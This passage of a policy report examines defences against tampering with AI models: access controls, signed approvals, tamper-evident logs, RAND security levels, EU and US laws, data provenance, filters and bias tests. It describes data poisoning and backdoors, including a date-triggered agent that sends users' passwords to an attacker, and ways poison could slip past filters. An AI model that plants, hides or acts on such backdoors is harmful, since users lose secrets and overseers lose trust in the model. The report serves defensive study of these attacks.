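
P(bad change succeeds) = P(requester is compromised) × P(approver fails to stop it)

Suppose every change needs a second employee's approval, and each employee's account has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control. If the approver fails only when an attacker controls that account too, and the two events are independent, the chance of an unauthorised change getting through is 0.01%. If the approver accepts nine in ten requests without reading them, the chance is about 0.9%, close to the 1% with no approver. The events may also not be independent, because one batch of fraudulent emails can deceive both people.

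The software also has to reject any change that lacks approval. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt, but somebody bypassed it in May 2025. At its third security level, RAND recommends enforcing security rules through code instead of relying on staff to follow them. For example, a chatbot's server could load a system prompt only if it carries two valid digital signatures, which are codes that only the approvers' private keys can produce. The rule would have to cover all the instructions that reach the model, since Grok's old instructions returned in July through a different piece of software.

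A log records who changed what and when. An intruder with enough access may try to delete the incriminating entry, so a good log makes deletions and edits visible. One common design gives each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the previous entry's fingerprint:

fₙ = H(entryₙ, fₙ₋₁)

H is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. Changing even one letter of the data gives a different fingerprint, so altering entry 40 changes its fingerprint and every one after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the institution should store recent fingerprints somewhere else. It can also use drives that write data once and can't overwrite it, which Banerjee and Aarne suggest for training data too.

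Logs let an institution find out afterwards what happened, but they don't block changes. With a reliable log, McKinsey could have determined whether anyone had edited its assistant's prompts.

The last control is to check that the model in service is the one somebody approved. The institution calculates a fingerprint of the approved weights, then periodically tests whether

H(weights in service) = H(approved weights)

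Checking the fingerprint of the running model's weights catches an attacker who has replaced the model. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally run this check through a channel built into the hardware, because an intruder who controls the server might otherwise report the right fingerprint while running different weights.

The check works only if the weights stay the same. During training they change at every step, so there is no approved fingerprint to compare them with. Developers could save the weights, data and settings at each step for an auditor to examine, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to take an impractical amount of storage. Auditors would also struggle to repeat a training run exactly. Rapid updates cause a similar difficulty, since a company that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor describes doing, would need a new approval each time.

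### Three failures compared

The table shows how these controls apply to the contractor's shared login, an employee who bypasses the review to change a prompt, and an intruder who edits fine-tuning examples at a data supplier before delivery.

| Control | Shared login | Bypassed prompt review | Altered dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual credentials and multi-factor login | Stops the group if the contractor keeps his hardware key; fails if he passes on a code | No effect, because the employee's login is genuine | Stops a thief who has only a password; often fails against a stolen software key |
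| Least privilege | Limits the group to what the contractor's job requires | Works only if the employee had no need to edit prompts | Reduces the number of keys worth stealing |
| Separate permissions for use and change | Blocks uploads and prompt edits, but not conversations | No effect if editing prompts is part of the job | Blocks a key that can only read the examples |
| Isolated supplier environment | Keeps the group out of other systems | No effect | Stops the intruder reaching the developer's systems, but not the altered batch |
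| Prompt removal of access | Works only if the contract has ended | Works only if the employee has left | Works if the supplier cancels the key before the thief uses it |
| Two-person approval | Blocks changes to shared files and prompts, but not to the contractor's own memory | Stops the change if software enforces the rule | Stops a lone editor if the supplier enforces it; otherwise a reviewer has to spot the poison |
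| Tamper-evident log | Records the contractor's name for everything the group did | Identifies the account that made the change | Shows which examples changed, if the supplier keeps such a log |
| Serving check | Finds nothing, because the weights are unchanged | Catches the change only if it covers prompts | Finds nothing, because the developer approved a model trained on the poison |

For the shared login, separating permission to use the system from permission to change it gives the institute the most protection at the least cost. The group could still read the contractor's conversations and slant his stored memory, but it couldn't affect the economist. For the bypassed review, enforced approval is the only control in the table that reliably prevents the change.

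The altered dataset is the hardest case because most of the useful controls belong to the supplier. The developer can fingerprint each batch on arrival and check it again just before training, which would catch edits made in between. Edits made before arrival would already be in the fingerprinted file, so the developer would need the supplier's records to find them.

### RAND's five security levels

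RAND's 2024 report sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should withstand. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The last column lists measures that would also make tampering harder.

| Level | Attackers a system should withstand | New measures that also hinder tampering |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, least privilege, access logs |
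| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Hardware keys, logs of all sensitive interactions, reviews of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, frequent comparison with an approved system configuration |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware protection for logs, a security team with the power to resist other departments |
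| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Software and hardware made internally or by an extremely reliable source |

The contractor's shared login would be a problem at SL2, which doesn't cover insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so it also helps against outsiders who pass for them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products and expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

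RAND designed the levels around theft. Its study covered only the stealing, copying or imitation of weights, and treated integrity as important but out of scope. It focused on weights partly because they are easier to guard than training data, which developers often take from public sources or buy from commercial suppliers. This focus makes sense for theft, because a thief who takes only the training data still has to pay for the training. But it leaves out one of the main ways to tamper with a model, which is through its training data.

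Some of the strongest measures against theft do little against tampering. At SL4, for example, hardware limits how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them takes

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

Limiting how fast data can leave the network gives the security team time to notice someone stealing the model's weights, but it doesn't stop malicious training data from coming in. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models come to less than two megabytes of text. Encrypting the stored weights makes a stolen file useless, but it also doesn't stop someone with a valid login from changing the training data.

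Later work has still focused mostly on secrecy. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the levels to research methods and design knowledge, again to prevent disclosure. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements for data centres, starts from the same 2024 report. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent set of levels for integrity and want NIST to write voluntary guidance. A developer that reaches SL3 has many of the right controls for its weights, but until such guidance exists, reaching that level doesn't show whether the same controls protect its prompts and training data.

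### What developers disclose

Developers can't publish every detail of their security without helping attackers, so outsiders usually have only general descriptions. In 2023, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI published voluntary safety frameworks that promised security in proportion to a model's risk. RAND found in 2024 that such frameworks had not yet defined concrete plans for security measures.

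Companies generally don't say which of RAND's levels they meet. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI about protecting data centres and weights, the speaker warns that her estimate of developers' level is "not publicly stated anywhere". She also says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expects this to become less common. A company that does this would fall short of SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers. She doesn't name any company, so her remark is weak evidence about any particular developer.

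Promises about internal approvals are also harder to check than promises about published material. An outside programmer could find a gap in Grok's published prompts, but testing xAI's promised checks on employees' edits requires someone independent to inspect the company's systems or try to get a change past its reviewers. Banerjee and Aarne propose that US intelligence agencies test developers' infrastructure in this way, and that private security companies try to poison the developers' models.

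### Legal duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, requiring access to a model or ordering a recall. Developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means.

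The code's security measures apply to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, these measures include multi-factor login and restrictions on sharing accounts and devices. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also lists protection against insider threats, and notes that the appropriate measures depend on a stated "Security Goal". Two developers with different goals could therefore use different controls and still follow the code.

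Like RAND's levels, the code is mainly about secrecy. ASIS International describes the code's purpose as preventing unauthorised releases, access or theft. METR's (2025) template for a company framework based on the code lists encryption of weights and limits on unmonitored access by staff. It also notes an exemption for models less capable than at least one open-weight model on the market. The exemption is reasonable for theft, since a thief could download a better model for free, but it is poorly suited to tampering, because a bank or ministry that relies on the weaker model can still get altered answers from it.

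The code also doesn't cover organisations like the economist's institute. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. It therefore gives no guidance to an institute on protecting the prompt and document store it adds to somebody else's model.

### Legal duties in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Alston & Bird, addresses tampering more directly. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that the framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer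 by internal or external parties".

That wording covers dishonest employees as well as hackers, and changes as well as theft. But it doesn't mention system prompts or training data, and it leaves the choice of controls to the developer. The developer may also remove details from the published version to protect its security or trade secrets. The law does prohibit materially false statements about whether a developer follows its framework, so a company that promises two-person approval but doesn't require it takes a legal risk.

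SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Changing a model's weights without permission counts as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or meets another part of the definition, such as the one for catastrophic harm. If an attacker replaced a model with one that slanted every answer about pensions, the developer would probably not have to report it.

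New York came close to adopting a broader rule. The original RAISE bill, on the New York State Senate's website, counted both unauthorised use of a model and a critical failure of the controls on modifying it as safety incidents. It didn't require anyone to have been hurt, only evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Mythos Preview intrusion might have qualified as a safety incident under that bill.

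The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the broader definition with California's but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. As California does, it requires developers to describe how they protect weights from modification. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's financial regulator, which has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade, will have broad powers to make rules under the Act. The regulator might use these powers to ask for more specific controls.

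Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that a first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million.

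Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official version that precedes the final law, a developer hires an auditor each year, gives it the unredacted documents it needs, and publishes a redacted copy of the report. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. An audit would reveal a developer that had promised two-person approval but let staff skip it, though a developer that had promised very little could pass more easily.

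### Slower research and fewer people with access

Banerjee and Aarne recommend these controls but accept that many of them significantly reduce productivity and that companies avoid them for this reason. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to a developer's weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

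RAND suggests reducing the conflict by letting researchers work on the weights through restricted software that makes copying difficult. The same approach could work for changes if researchers could alter experimental copies freely but needed a second person's approval before anything from an experiment reached the public model. Approval would then delay only the final step. The approver would also have to check any dataset first used in an experiment, because poisoned data could enter the public model that way.

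Restricting knowledge also has drawbacks. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work on data filters between teams, so that one handles spam and another looks for hidden messages. A dishonest employee would then understand only part of the system and find it harder to create poisoned data that passed every filter. But they concede that this could make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few researchers who understand the whole system.

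Limiting access to the weights reduces the number of people who can steal them, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice an unexplained change. A developer can get some of both benefits by letting only a few people make changes while many more can read the record of those changes. The filters' inner workings should stay secret, but more people can be allowed to see who changed a filter and when.

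### Executives who can override the controls

Executives are harder to stop because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, they can override controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as evidence of what can happen when powerful people lack accountability. None of those cases involved AI, but they show that senior staff sometimes deceive regulators and customers for years despite formal controls.

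Two-person approval offers little protection against an executive if the second approver works for them. A developer could require the second approval to come from outside the executive's chain of command, including for emergency overrides. It could also send copies of the log to an outside organisation, so that nobody inside could remove an entry unnoticed. At SL4, RAND calls for a security team that other parts of the company can't pressure into compromising on security, and for vetting investors and others with influence. Illinois's auditors will have to assess whether a developer has given named senior staff real authority over its internal controls, which could reveal that the chief executive routinely overrules the security chief.

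Employees may notice problems that auditors miss, and Illinois's law protects whistleblowers. But the engrossed text defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer ordered to secretly add a political instruction to a prompt might not fit that definition.

Access controls also can't stop a change that the person in charge is entitled to make, such as the edit to Grok's prompt that xAI approved over the 4 July weekend in 2025.

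## Can records of where data came from keep poisoned material out?

Access controls protect a training set once a developer has it, but most pretraining text comes from websites whose content the developer doesn't control. The developer therefore also needs provenance, a record of where each document came from and what happened to it before training.

### From web page to training batch

Suppose a developer's crawler (a program that collects web pages) copies a regional newspaper's article about pension reform. The developer's software extracts the text, filters it, has a language model rewrite it in cleaner prose, and mixes it with thousands of other documents. The table shows what the developer could record at each step, drawing on recommendations from Banerjee and Aarne and from *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity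 agency CISA, and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

| Step | What to record | How it helps later |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Web address, date and time, fingerprint of the page | Finds other pages from the same source |
| Text extraction | Software version, fingerprint of the extracted text | Shows whether the developer's own software caused a change |
| Filtering | Which filters ran, and which version of each | Finds what a weakened filter let through |
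| Rewriting | Which model wrote the new text, fingerprint of the result | Finds everything a compromised model wrote |
| Correction by hand | Who made the change and who approved it | Finds other changes by the same people |
| Batching | Which training batch contained the document, and when | Finds the last saved model from before the document |

The fingerprints are hashes. The NSA recommends a signed ledger that allows additions but not edits or deletions, although it acknowledges that developers sometimes have to delete old material. Each lasting change to a document gets a new entry, so the earlier version remains. When a training run starts, the software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest keeping copies in several locations and recalculating their hashes regularly.

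Banerjee and Aarne call it critical to record which model wrote each synthetic text. Their reason is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a hidden preference from harmless-looking text written by another model built on the same base model. Without these records, a developer that found a planted preference in one of its models could not tell which training documents that model had written.

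### One altered file and one poisoned file

Suppose the crawler copies the newspaper article on 3 March and the developer stores its hash. In April the political group gets hold of a stolen key and adds a sentence to the stored copy, calling itself the leading authority on pensions. On 1 May, just before training, the software recalculates the hash and finds that

H(article on 1 May) ≠ H(article on 3 March)

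The software rejects the file, and the developer restores the article from another copy. The group would also have had to change the stored hash to escape detection, so the hash belongs in a ledger that the stolen key can't edit.

Now suppose the group hacks the newspaper's website on 1 March and adds the same sentence there. The crawler copies the altered article two days later, and the developer hashes it. Nobody touches the file again, so on 1 May

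H(article on 1 May) = H(article on 3 March)

The poisoned article passes the check because its recorded web address, time and hash are all correct. The hash shows only that the file has not changed since 3 March.

If the newspaper had published a hash when its editors approved the article, the developer could have spotted the difference. For image collections that consist of web addresses, the NSA recommends that the compiler hash each image when listing it and that users discard any download that doesn't match. Some of the collections that Carlini and colleagues examined already work this way. This check doesn't catch images that were already poisoned when the compiler listed them, and it also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing.

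The NSA points out that ordinary crawled pages have no approved original version to hash. Legitimate pages also change all the time, sometimes completely, so a large change isn't a reliable warning sign.

### Signatures, bills of materials and content credentials

A hash doesn't show who produced a file. A digital signature does, provided that only the signer has the private key. The signer doesn't have to sign billions of files separately. Software can hash each file and then hash the list of results:

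root = H(f₁, f₂, …, fₙ)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the hashes of the individual files. Changing any file changes its hash and therefore the root, so one signature on the root protects the whole dataset.

Signatures could protect training examples while they are still with a supplier such as Mercor. If specialists signed each answer when they finished it, an intruder's edit would invalidate the signature, unless the intruder had also stolen the specialist's key. A dishonest specialist could still sign a poisoned answer. Banerjee and Aarne say that suppliers need better ways to assure customers that nobody has tampered with the data, and that this needs more research.

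Developers can sign models in the same way. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a signed record for each saved version, including its data sources, training settings and test results. An institution that downloads the model can then confirm that it has the file the developer released, but the signature would be just as valid if the model had been trained on poisoned data.

A bill of materials for ordinary software lists the libraries inside a program. One for a model would list the base model, the datasets and the training software. If somebody discovers that a dataset is poisoned, an institution with such a list can quickly check whether its model was trained on that dataset. Most public models lack this information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% listed a base model and only 7.1% listed their training datasets.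 Many of these models are probably abandoned experiments, since only 7.7% had received at least one "like", so the figures may not reflect the models people use.

Content credentials are signed notes attached to a photo, video or other file, recording who made it and how they edited it. The NSA recommends them but quotes a warning that they don't establish whether the content is true. They would help a developer reject a forged video carrying a ministry's name, but the political group could attach valid credentials to its own pamphlets.

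### Proving which data trained a model

All these records depend on the developer's honesty, because a developer could sign one dataset and train on another. Researchers have proposed several ways for outsiders to check. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) traces the idea to Proof-of-Learning, a proposal that developers keep evidence of the whole training process, not just a hash of the finished model.

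Some newer proposals use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one called ZkAudit. The developer first publishes commitments, which fix the dataset and the weights without disclosing them, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as how many documents mention the political group, and trust the answer without reading the documents.

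Proofs of training are hard to produce because training a large model involves an enormous number of calculations, and proving that each one was correct takes far more computation than doing it. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), several existing methods work only on tiny models. The survey describes researchers as only beginning to define and prototype such proofs. *ZKPROV* (2025) reports generating proofs for language models in under a second, but these tie a model's response to an authorised dataset, and whoever authorised the dataset may have missed poison in it.

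*Training Witnesses* proposes to cut the cost by checking random samples. It also aims to prove that a developer did not use a particular document, whereas statistical methods can usually show only that a developer did use one. Sampling is well suited to catching cheating on a large scale. If a developer used undeclared data in a share c of its training steps, and an auditor checks k steps at random, the chance of missing all the undeclared data is roughly

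(1 − c)ᵏ

If 1% of training steps used undeclared data, a random check of 500 steps would miss it 0.7% of the time. If 250 steps out of a million did, the same check would miss it 88% of the time. This is a general calculation, not a test of any proposal, but it suggests that an auditor would need many more samples to find a few hundred hidden documents.

The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it can establish | Current state |
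|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Nobody has changed the file since somebody hashed it | In use, including by some large image collections |
| Signed datasets and models | Who approved the file, and that it is unchanged | Established technology that the NSA recommends for AI data |
| Bills of materials | Which data and models went into a model | Partial; few public models name their datasets |
| Content credentials | Who made a file and how they edited it | Available, but no evidence of truth |
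| Proofs of training | Which data produced the weights | Research |

### How accurate would a filter have to be?

Even a perfect proof that a model was trained on the declared data would not keep out the hacked newspaper article, because the article would be part of that data. To exclude it, the developer has to judge the content of each document, and there are too many documents to do that without automatic filters.

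Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate these would have to be, starting from the experiment in which 250 documents planted a backdoor. They take the average length as 1,150 tokens, which makes about 287,000 tokens of poison. If a filter catches a share t of the poison, the attacker has to supply

tokens needed = 287,000 / (1 − t)

A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents raises the total an attacker needs to about 287 million tokens, or 250,000 documents. Banerjee and Aarne then imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens (20 per weight). The attacker's 287 million tokens would be 0.00029% of that training data. With a filter that catches 99%, the attacker would need 29 million tokens, or 0.000029%.

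Souly and colleagues reported an average of 1,680 tokens per document, which would raise the total at 99.9% to 420 million tokens but wouldn't affect the argument.

The attack is harder than the tiny percentages suggest, because someone still has to publish 250,000 documents and get a developer to collect them. The political group has only three hundred pages. A state could manage it, though, since the Pravda network published about 14 times as many articles in 2024 as the attack requires.

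The calculation also assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model of any size. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the imagined model is about 385 times larger on both measures. Nobody has tested the assumption at anything near that size. A backdoor that did something more useful to an attacker than produce gibberish, as the experiment's did, might also need far more poisoned documents.

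Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that the calculation also assumes the filter raises no false alarms. If it wrongly removed 1% of the clean text, it would discard a trillion harmless tokens to catch 287 million poisoned ones, so only about one removed token in 3,500 would be poisoned. The developer's staff couldn't check that much text by hand, and losing it could make the model less capable. Developers therefore have a reason to set their filters less strictly than the calculation requires.

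The 99.9% rate also depends on the attacker, though the formula treats it as fixed. Documents written in the same style will tend to pass or fail together, so an attacker who finds a style that the filter misses might need little more than the original 250 documents. In *Phantom Transfer*, a judge told exactly what to look for still missed nearly all the poisoned fine-tuning examples. If an attacker instead publishes 250,000 documents with the same trigger phrase, a developer who notices the phrase can remove them all with one search.

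### Testing filters with planted samples

An insider might weaken a filter before sending poisoned data through it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing for this by planting documents that the filter should catch. If these start getting through, somebody may have tampered with the filter.

This works well for finding a badly weakened filter. If its catch rate had fallen to 90%, at least one of 50 planted documents would get through 99.5% of the time. But to be 95% confident that a filter catches at least 99.9% of poison, the developer would need it to catch about 3,000 planted documents without a miss. A filter that misses 0.1% has about a 5% chance of doing that, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

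Planted samples test only for kinds of poison the developer already knows about. An insider who has seen the samples can adjust the filter to catch those and little else, so the people who maintain the filter shouldn't choose them. The developer also needs a list of the samples' hashes so that it can remove any the filter misses before they poison its own model.

### Choosing sources instead of judging text

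The NSA calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and doesn't prescribe a method. For crawled data, it suggests relying on agreement between sources. For example, a developer could accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker then couldn't get a poisoned pair accepted by buying one expired domain. But this kind of rule might easily let through articles that a network publishes on 150 of its own sites, and it would exclude a newspaper's exclusive report.

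The guide has better advice on Wikipedia, where an attacker can time a false edit for just before the site copies its articles. It suggests copying the articles in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. Both give volunteers more time to remove false text, though the NSA acknowledges that reviewers may miss subtle changes.

In its guide, the NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. This advice now looks doubtful, because Souly and colleagues later found that much larger amounts of clean text didn't stop their backdoor. Extra clean data may still help against a planted opinion.

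The NSA also advises organisations not to use crawled data for now if they can't check it properly. An institute that fine-tunes a model on its own papers can follow this advice, but the model it starts from was almost certainly trained on web data. The guide recommends asking that model's developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material, though this wouldn't cover poison that nobody has found yet.

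### What developers have to publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, not to expose tampering. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form, a "common minimal baseline" that covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data.

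Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) devised 242 checks for public summaries of training content in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. In January 2026 they found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They assessed five documents from other developers. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, scored 93% for transparency. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as the required summary, scored 33%.

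Developers published more summaries as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the Commission could start enforcing the rule. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that developers had published at least 39 by 7 August. The typical grade for transparency was a C. No developer named the websites it had crawled, although the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the template as asking for "the top 10% of all domain names". The lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

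An investigator who found poisoned pages on a particular website couldn't use OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) to find out whether the model had trained on them. The summary, published on 2 September for the company's flagship model, gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens" and the period of crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. It lists Common Crawl as a source without naming the version, and describes the crawled sites only by category, such as government resources and community sites.

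The summary is more useful for understanding other ways the model could be influenced. According to the summary, OpenAI may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings, so what a user types could affect the model's weights. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 also wrote some of the training data. If somebody found a hidden preference in one of those models, GPT-6 Astra would be an obvious model to check next.

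Publishing a list of crawled sites would help attackers decide where to post comments or which expired domains to buy, so developers have a security reason to keep some details private. They could instead give the full list to a regulator or independent auditor. Security is a weaker reason to hide which version of Common Crawl they used, since attackers can't change an old collection.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish information about their AI training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists 12 kinds of required information, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when developers collected the data, how they cleaned or modified it, and whether they used synthetic data. But the law requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't define how detailed that should be. xAI is challenging the law in court. *Can California force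 AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to temporarily block the law, and that an appeals court had not published a decision on xAI's appeal by 28 November.

### How well people document their datasets

The public summaries might be vague because companies keep their good records private. That would not explain why many openly shared datasets also lack basic documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that 34.7% of 3,338 datasets had no README, the file that normally explains what a dataset contains.

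Existing documentation can also be wrong. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited datasets that developers use to make models safer, and had to piece together some details from scattered tables. In two cases, a paper's summary and methods section gave different origins for the data. These were probably honest mistakes, but an investigator following the summary would have started in the wrong place.

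*MÖVE* (2026), a comparison of models for German public authorities, found that almost all had poorly documented training data. Developers that had signed the EU's code of practice scored only slightly better overall, mostly on information about how to use the model. *MÖVE* therefore advises public bodies choosing a model not to treat a signature on the code as evidence of thorough documentation.

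Better records are possible if people do the work. The Data Provenance Initiative, a digital library, has manually recorded the sources and licences of many datasets. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large open collection of training text, used those records to choose datasets of questions, summaries and similar tasks. It accepted only datasets that had an open licence, drew on recognised public-domain sources and contained no text written by a model. The reasons were mainly legal, but the last two rules also exclude anonymous uploads and anything a compromised model might have written.

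## Can an institution tell that its model has been altered, and repair it?

An institution that rents or downloads a model seldom has the training data, so it has to look for tampering in the model's answers or, if it has a copy of the model, in the weights.

### Measuring a political slant

A broad political slant is the easiest change to find, because it appears in many answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

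In OpenAI's test for political bias, GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than the company's earlier models, and o3 had the most biased score of those, at 0.138. Angry liberal questions pulled the answers furthest from neutral. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any political bias. But most conversations aren't political, so that share could stay low even if a model slanted every answer about pensions.

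Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model gave both sides equally thorough help. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97%, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades on 92% of the pairs it checked, which reduces the concern about a developer grading its own model. A bigger concern is that Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but ran Gemini and GPT-5 without, although it had found that system prompts affect the result.

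In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models for inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates for DeepSeek V3.1 as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so a filter on DeepSeek's website can't explain the difference.

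Testing in one language can miss most of a slant. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that this model, from another Chinese company, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had added questions to its test by then, so these figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's. A model can also show a slant by refusing to answer. Desmarais (2026), in *China’s AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds*, reports that Chinese models refused political questions, or answered them inaccurately, more often than other models did.

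None of these tests can show who caused a slant. A model that repeats official Chinese views may have learned them from one-sided text, its developer's deliberate training or an intruder's poisoned examples.

### Neutral compared with what?

OpenAI took its standard of neutrality from its own Model Spec, a document setting out how its models should behave. Even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate the standard didn't score a perfect zero. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5 was the company's least biased model so far, but it came fifth of six in Anthropic's ranking.

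CAISI compared DeepSeek with American models, but those aren't a fixed, neutral baseline. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune that some of them also favour Beijing more in Chinese than in English. Institutions can also ask users whether a model seems slanted. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats thought popular models leaned left. Their agreement makes the result harder to dismiss as partisan complaint, but users may also see a slant in an answer that accurately reports one-sided evidence.

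An institution looking for tampering can avoid much of this argument by comparing the model with its own earlier answers. Suppose that when the institute approved its assistant, a share p₁ of the answers to a set of pension questions favoured the political group's policy, and that the share is now p₂. To have an 80% chance of noticing the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the institute needs roughly

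n = 7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

questions on each occasion. A rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 questions, which a program can ask overnight. A rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800. The formula assumes that the answers are independent, so rewording one question 200 times won't do. The institute also has to repeat the test whenever its supplier announces an update, or it will mistake ordinary changes for an attack.

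### Why a hidden trigger escapes ordinary tests

In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an AI agent on pairs of conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical except that the poisoned one had a 2026 date in the system prompt and ended with a command that sent the user's passwords or keys to the attacker. The agent then issued the command only when the date was in 2026, so tests run with a 2025 date would not have revealed the problem.

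An attacker can make discovery even less likely by requiring two triggers at once. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a coding model that misbehaves only when its input contains both signs of American software and a particular company's name. If each trigger appears by chance in one test prompt in a thousand, independently of the other, both appear in one prompt in a million.

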